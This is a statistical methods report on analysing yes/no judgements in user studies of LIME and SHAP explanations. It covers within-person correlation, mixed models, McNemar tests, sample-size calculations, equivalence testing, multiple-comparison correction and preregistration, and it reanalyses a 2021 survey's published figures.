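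Asking for ratings after the comprehension test keeps the rating questions from influencing the test answers, but a hard test may lower the ratings. Every group takes the same test, so the comparison between groups remains fair as long as nobody sees their score before giving ratings. The no-explanation group skips only the questions about the explanation.

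## How should yes/no answers be analysed, and how many participants are needed?

If twenty people each judge ten cases, they produce 200 yes/no answers, but those answers contain much less information than one answer each from 200 people. The calculations below show how much less for the 2021 sales survey. They are this report's own and use only the figures that Saluja and colleagues published.

### Ten answers from one person

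Some people say yes easily and others rarely do, so a participant's first nine answers often predict the tenth. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a pet-food company that measures how much cats eat of two new recipes. The company has data from 56 meals, but only seven cats took part, so the test is weaker than the number of meals suggests.

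The LIME group said yes 43% of the time. If every answer had independently had a 43% chance of being yes, people's totals out of ten would have differed only by luck, with a variance of 10 × 0.43 × 0.57 = 2.45. The actual variance was 12.22, about five times as large.

This excess reveals how strongly one person's answers resemble each other. If each of *k* answers has a probability *p* of being yes, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of a person's total is

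$$\text{Var}(\text{total}) = k\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. For the LIME group it is 12.22 / 2.45 = 4.99, so *ρ* = (4.99 − 1) / 9 = 0.44. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, a study of Australian general practice, used the same formula. Dividing the 200 answers by the design effect gives the effective number of answers, which is how many independent answers would estimate the percentage of yeses equally well.

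| | LIME | SHAP | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers | 43% | 41% | 3.5% |
| Variance of totals if answers were independent | 2.45 | 2.42 | 0.34 |
| Actual variance of totals | 12.22 | 15.78 | 1.29 |
| Design effect | 4.99 | 6.52 | 3.83 |
| Within-person correlation | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Effective number of answers, out of 200 | 40 | 31 | 52 |

These are rough estimates. With 20 people per group, the difference between 0.44 and 0.61 could easily be chance, and the last column depends on the three people in its group who ever said yes. If some months were easier to understand than others, independent answers would vary less than the table assumes, so the true correlations would be slightly higher.

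Ignoring the correlation between answers from the same person can make a chance difference look statistically significant. Suppose one group says yes in 43% of its 200 answers and another in 32% of its 200. A test that treats all 400 answers as independent gives a p-value of 0.02. A test that compares participants' totals gives 0.36 if those totals vary as much as they did in the 2021 explanation groups.

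Showing each person more cases barely improves precision. With a correlation of 0.44, going from ten cases to twenty lowers the variance of a group's average percentage by only about 6%, while doubling the number of people halves it. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that in the extreme case, where everyone in a cluster is identical, measuring more than one of them has no advantage. More cases do, however, make the results depend less on a few unusual ones.

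Researchers planning a survey have to guess the correlation. Rago and colleagues assumed a low value of 0.2 for their ratings. With two ratings per person for each kind of explanation, this gave a design effect of only 1.2. With ten yes/no answers per person, the same correlation would give a design effect of 2.8, and judging by the 2021 figures, even that is probably too low.

### Who gave the seven yes answers

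As mentioned earlier, only one pattern fits the published figures for the seven yeses in the no-explanation group: five from one person and one each from two others. The variance was 1.292. Multiplying it by 19 and adding 7²/20 gives the sum of everyone's squared totals:

$$19 \times 1.292 + \frac{7^2}{20} = 24.55 + 2.45 = 27.0$$

The only whole numbers that add up to 7 and whose squares add up to 27 are 5, 1 and 1. The squares would have added up to 29 for a split of 5 and 2, and 25 for a split of 4 and 3.

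The variance of 0.867 in one of the paper's tables is a misprint. It would make the sum of squares 18.9, but squares of whole numbers always add up to a whole number. The published *t* of 4.81 also fits a variance of 1.292, not 0.867.

### What the t-test gets right

Saluja and colleagues compared participants' totals, so each group supplied 20 numbers. This avoided the mistake of counting 200 answers as 200 people. They also used a version of the t-test that allows for different variances, because the two groups' variances clearly differed.

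For each difference, the test gives a p-value and a 95% confidence interval, which is a plausible range for the difference. The LIME group's average was 3.95 higher than the no-explanation group's (interval about 2.2 to 5.7), and the SHAP group's was 3.75 higher (about 1.8 to 5.7). Both explanation groups said yes much more often, although the different question wording may be part of the reason.

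A t-test works best when totals roughly follow a bell curve, but 17 of the 20 totals in the no-explanation group were zero. A cruder check that avoids this problem is to count how many people in each group said yes at least five times. The LIME group's median was 5, so at least ten of its members did, compared with one person in the no-explanation group. Fisher's exact test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the totals, gives a p-value of about 0.003 for ten against one. The same result holds for the SHAP group, which had the same median.

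### Differences between cases

A test on each person's total applies only to new people judging the same ten months. All three groups saw the same months, so a month that was easy for everyone gave no group an advantage. But the LIME chart may have been clear for some months and confusing for others, in which case the size of its benefit depends on which months the researchers picked.

Suppose that LIME's effect on the percentage of yeses varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Sampling ten months would add a standard error of 20/√10 = 6.3 points, or 0.63 cases out of ten, however many people take part. The standard error for LIME against no explanation would rise from 0.82 to 1.04, and *t* would fall from 4.8 to 3.8. The result would still be clear, but a weaker one could lose statistical significance. The paper reports no results for individual months,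 so readers can't tell how large this variation was.

Data from psychology suggest that the problem can be serious. Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2016), in *Modeling stimulus variation in three common implicit attitude tasks*, reanalysed data from tests in which people respond quickly to words and faces. The usual analysis, which gives each person one score and ignores differences between the words and faces, inflated the test statistics by about 60%, even though the datasets averaged more than 3,000 people.

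### A model with people and cases

A logistic mixed model keeps every answer and allows for both kinds of variation. For a survey with LIME, SHAP and no-explanation groups, it could be

$$\log\frac{\mu_{ij}}{1-\mu_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_L L_i + \beta_S S_i + u_i + c_j + a_j L_i + b_j S_i$$

Here *μ*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that person *i* says yes to case *j*. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a yes, which is 0 for a probability of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. *L*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if person *i* is in the LIME group and 0 otherwise, and *S*<sub>i</sub> is defined the same way for the SHAP group.

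The *β* terms are the average effects that the researcher wants to know. The other terms describe individual people and cases:

- *u*<sub>i</sub> is how readily person *i* says yes;
- *c*<sub>j</sub> is how easy case *j* is without an explanation;
- *a*<sub>j</sub> and *b*<sub>j</sub> are how much more or less than average the LIME and SHAP charts help with case *j*.

The model assumes each of these follows a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates each curve's width. For example, if *u*<sub>i</sub> has a standard deviation of 2 and an average person says yes half the time, someone one standard deviation above average says yes 88% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below does so 12% of the time.

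The last two terms are easy to leave out because the software will run without them. Barr and colleagues show that when the effect of a condition varies, models without such terms can produce "catastrophically high" rates of false positives. In a within-subject survey, the explanation may help some people more than others, so the model also needs a term for each person's response to it. Rago and colleagues' models of right and wrong answers allowed for differences between people's overall scores, but not for differences in how much each person gained from one explanation over the other.

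Ten cases are few for estimating how much cases vary, and the software may fail to produce a stable estimate. Twenty or thirty would be better, and not every participant has to see all of them. Researchers should also convert the results from log-odds back into percentages, because few readers can picture a rise of 1.5 in log-odds, and its effect on the percentage of yeses depends on the person's starting percentage.

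### When almost nobody says yes

The 2021 no-explanation group would be a problem for this model because it gave so few yes answers. The overall odds of a yes were 86/114 = 0.75 with LIME and 7/193 = 0.036 without an explanation, so LIME multiplied the odds by about 21. Without the one person who said yes five times, the second figure would be 2/188 and the ratio would rise to 71, while the difference in average totals would only rise from 3.95 to 4.19. If nobody in the no-explanation group had said yes, the ratio would have been infinite.

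*Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* (Sterzinger and Kosmidis, 2022) shows what the software does in this situation. Its data record whether sea stars attacked coral guarded by crabs, shrimp, both or neither. Sea stars attacked unguarded coral almost every time, and every time once one unusual observation was removed, as in an earlier analysis. The true estimates were then infinite, but the software stopped early and printed extreme, finite numbers. Two standard fitting procedures estimated the effect of having both guards as −17.7 and −17.2, with standard errors above 10. A researcher who divided either estimate by its standard error would have concluded that a very large effect was not significant.

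Their remedy adds a mild penalty that keeps the estimates finite. It gave an effect of −9.6 with a standard error of 3.6. Another remedy pulls estimates towards zero using default settings, but Sterzinger and Kosmidis found that it pulled them too far. Its estimate for the same comparison also changed with the researcher's choice of baseline condition, from 4.7 with one baseline to 5.8 with the other.

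*The effects of semantic similarity on Mandarin speakers’ referential expressions* describes a language experiment with a similar problem. Speakers in one condition never repeated a noun phrase, so the researchers switched to a Bayesian version of the model for that outcome. Survey researchers should choose such a method before they see the data, since the choice can change the estimate a good deal. Avoiding a baseline near zero, for example by showing people readable inputs, would be even better.

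### Two answers from each person

If each participant gives one answer with an explanation and one without, McNemar's test is enough. Suppose 30 people judge one forecast with a chart and an equally difficult one without, and half of them see the chart first:

| | Yes with chart | No with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Yes without chart | 8 | 2 |
| No without chart | 9 | 11 |

Seventeen people said yes with the chart and ten said yes without it. The 19 who gave the same answer twice provide no evidence about which condition is better, so the test uses only the 11 who gave different answers. If the chart made no difference, each of them would have been equally likely to say yes in either condition. The test statistic is

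$$z = \frac{9-2}{\sqrt{9+2}} = 2.11$$

which gives a p-value of 0.035. A test that treated the two sets of answers as coming from different people, as Knapič and colleagues did with their endoscopy scores, would have given 0.069.

Statistical software offers several versions of McNemar's test, which can disagree when samples are small. For this table, the "exact" version gives a p-value of 0.065, while the mid-p version, which counts the observed result at half its probability, gives 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version and advise against ever using the exact one. They calculated how often each version would find an effect that didn't exist, in 9,595 situations. A test at the 5% level should do so at most 5% of the time. The mid-p version never exceeded that limit. The exact version rarely exceeded 3%,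 so it is more likely to miss real effects.

Each of these versions requires every pair of answers to be independent. If the 30 people each judged ten cases per condition, a researcher could form 300 pairs and put them all in one table, but the pairs from one person would resemble each other. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes this problem in a study where patients and their relatives answered many of the same questions. The researchers used an adjusted test, which can be written as

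$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2}$$

In a survey about explanations, *d*<sub>k</sub> would be person *k*'s share of yes answers with explanations minus their share without. Someone who said yes to six of ten cases with explanations and three of ten without would have a *d* of 0.3. Each person again contributes one number, much as in a paired t-test on totals.

The adjusted test accounts for repeated answers from the same person, but not for differences between cases. Researchers need the mixed model if they want to draw conclusions about cases they didn't show. They also need it if people judged different selections of cases, because otherwise someone who got easy cases would look like someone who says yes readily.

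### How many participants

Many studies are too small to answer their research questions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that studies in that field had 34.5 users on average. Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer, and only six of those listed this as a limitation.

The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is as large as the researcher supposes. For two groups of equal size, compared on their average totals, the number of people needed in each group is about

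$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *δ* is the true difference and *σ* is the standard deviation of the totals. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. Averaging the variances of the 2021 LIME and SHAP groups gives *σ*² = 14.0, so *σ* is 3.74.

| True difference, in cases out of ten | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55 |
| 1 | 220 |
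| 0.5 | 880 |
| 0.2 | 5,500 |

The last row shows the gap that Saluja and colleagues observed between LIME and SHAP. They suggested that a larger sample might make it significant. It might, but if the true gap is 0.2, one chart gets only two more yeses than the other in every hundred answers, and a survey would need about 11,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

With 20 people per group, the 2021 survey had 80% power to detect a difference between LIME and SHAP only if it was about 3.3 cases or more. It would have detected a true difference of one case about 13% of the time. The gaps between each method and the no-explanation group were so large that about a dozen people per group would probably have been enough to detect them.

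Researchers often enter a standard "medium" effect into G\*Power, a free program for calculating sample sizes, without deciding what difference matters. *Explanation Navigator* did this and arrived at 53 people for each of six conditions. For two groups, a medium effect is half a standard deviation. In a survey like the 2021 one, that would be 1.9 cases out of ten, which is a large improvement to expect when comparing two charts.

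A within-subject design needs fewer people. If people's totals with and without explanations have a correlation of 0.5, about 110 people could be enough to detect a difference of one case, compared with 440 split between two separate groups. If each person gives only one pair of answers, the number needed depends on how many people change their answer. If 30% change from no to yes and 10% from yes to no, McNemar's test needs about 77 people.

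These formulas leave out differences between cases. A researcher who plans to use a mixed model can estimate power by simulation instead. A program generates survey data with a chosen effect and chosen amounts of variation between people and cases, then fits the model and records whether the result is significant. After a thousand repetitions, the share of significant results estimates the power. Simulations also show whether adding cases would help more than adding people, and how often the model fails to fit because hardly anyone said yes.

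### Why p = 0.867 does not mean that LIME and SHAP are equal

The p-value of 0.867 for LIME against SHAP means that the data would be unsurprising if the two methods got equally many yeses, and almost as unsurprising if one method were somewhat better. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.2 cases in SHAP's favour to 2.6 in LIME's, so the survey couldn't rule out an advantage of two cases in ten for either method.

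Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for proof of no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal and found the words "no effect" in 108 articles. Almost all of those he checked had based that conclusion only on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, say this misreading is still widespread in science.

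To show that two methods are close enough, a researcher first sets upper and lower limits on the differences that would be too small to matter. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to test whether the difference is below the upper limit and the other to test whether it is above the lower limit. If both are significant, the methods are equivalent for practical purposes.

Suppose that a difference of less than two cases in ten doesn't matter. The standard error of the LIME–SHAP difference was 1.18, so the two tests are

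$$t_L = \frac{0.2 + 2}{1.18} = 1.86 \qquad t_U = \frac{0.2 - 2}{1.18} = -1.52$$

with one-sided p-values of 0.036 and 0.068. The survey rules out a SHAP advantage of two cases but not a LIME advantage of two cases, so it doesn't establish equivalence even within these generous limits. The 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion, since it runs from −1.8 to 2.2 and would have to fit entirely between −2 and 2.

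By Lakens's formula, a survey with the same variation would need about 60 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the groups differ by less than two cases, and 240 for less than one. Both figures assume that the true difference is zero.

The limits need a practical reason. Tomek and colleagues suggest, for example, asking what result would change people's decisions. A company that already uses SHAP might decide that fewer than one extra yes in every ten answers wouldn't justify replacing it. Choosing the limits after seeing the data would defeat their purpose, because a researcher can always find limits wide enough to succeed.

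### Testing many things at once

Saluja and colleagues tested three hypotheses and 14 correlations with age, gender and other characteristics. At the 5% significance level, about one test in 20 is significant by chance when no real effect exists.

Holm's method is a simple correction for multiple comparisons. The researcher compares the smallest of three p-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first one that is not below its threshold. The p-values for the two comparisons with the no-explanation group, 0.00008 and 0.001, are well below their thresholds. None of the 14 correlations would be significant after this correction, because the smallest p-value was 0.026 and the threshold would be 0.05/14 = 0.0036.

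Three significant results out of 14 is more than the 0.7 expected by chance, but all three came from the same 20 people in the LIME group. Characteristics such as gender and a technical background often go together, so one unusual mix of people could have produced all three results.

Holm's correction also works with paired answers. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, researchers gave five language models the same 100 questions. They tested for any difference among the five, then compared pairs of models using McNemar's test with Holm's correction. A survey in which each participant answers once with LIME, once with SHAP and once with no explanation could follow the same steps.

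A stricter significance threshold requires more participants. He and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.05 to 0.0125 because they had several hypotheses, and needed 244 participants for four groups. With four groups and the same assumed effect, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of explanations in predictive policing, needed about 179 at the usual threshold. The simplest way to avoid needing more participants is to name one main comparison in advance and call everything else exploratory.

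### Whom to exclude

Online studies exclude some participants who fail attention checks. The policing study recruited 209 people and kept 180, a loss of 14%. At that rate, a survey that needs 55 people per group should recruit 64. *Explanation Navigator* lost four of its 320 participants and ended up two short of its target of 318. He et al. avoided a shortfall by recruiting until they had enough valid participants, which is harmless as long as nobody looks at the results before deciding when to stop.

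Some common exclusion rules would badly distort the results of a yes/no survey. Researchers often remove people who give the same answer every time, assuming they weren't paying attention, and Wolsiefer and colleagues did so for one of their tasks. In the 2021 no-explanation group, this rule would have removed the 17 people who never said yes, even though they were probably paying attention and answering honestly. The average of the remaining three would have been 2.33 instead of 0.35, and the gap between the groups would have been much smaller.

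A safer attention check has nothing to do with the explanations, such as an item that tells people which button to press. Every group should get the same check. The researcher should report how many people failed it in each group, and whether the main result changes when those people are included rather than excluded.

### What to write down in advance

Each of these decisions gives researchers an opportunity to pick the analysis that favours their method, often without noticing. Preregistration removes most of that freedom. For a yes/no survey, the plan should state:

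- the main question and the one comparison that will answer it;
- the number of participants and the rule for stopping;
- the full model, including which effects may vary between people and between cases;
- what happens if the model fails or a group has almost no yes answers;
- the smallest difference that matters, if the researcher may want to claim equivalence;
- the correction for multiple tests, the exclusion rules and the treatment of missing answers.

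The researcher can test the analysis plan on invented data before anyone takes part, using the program that estimated the power. Publishing each person's answer to each case afterwards takes almost no effort and would let others try a different statistical model without working backwards from a variance.
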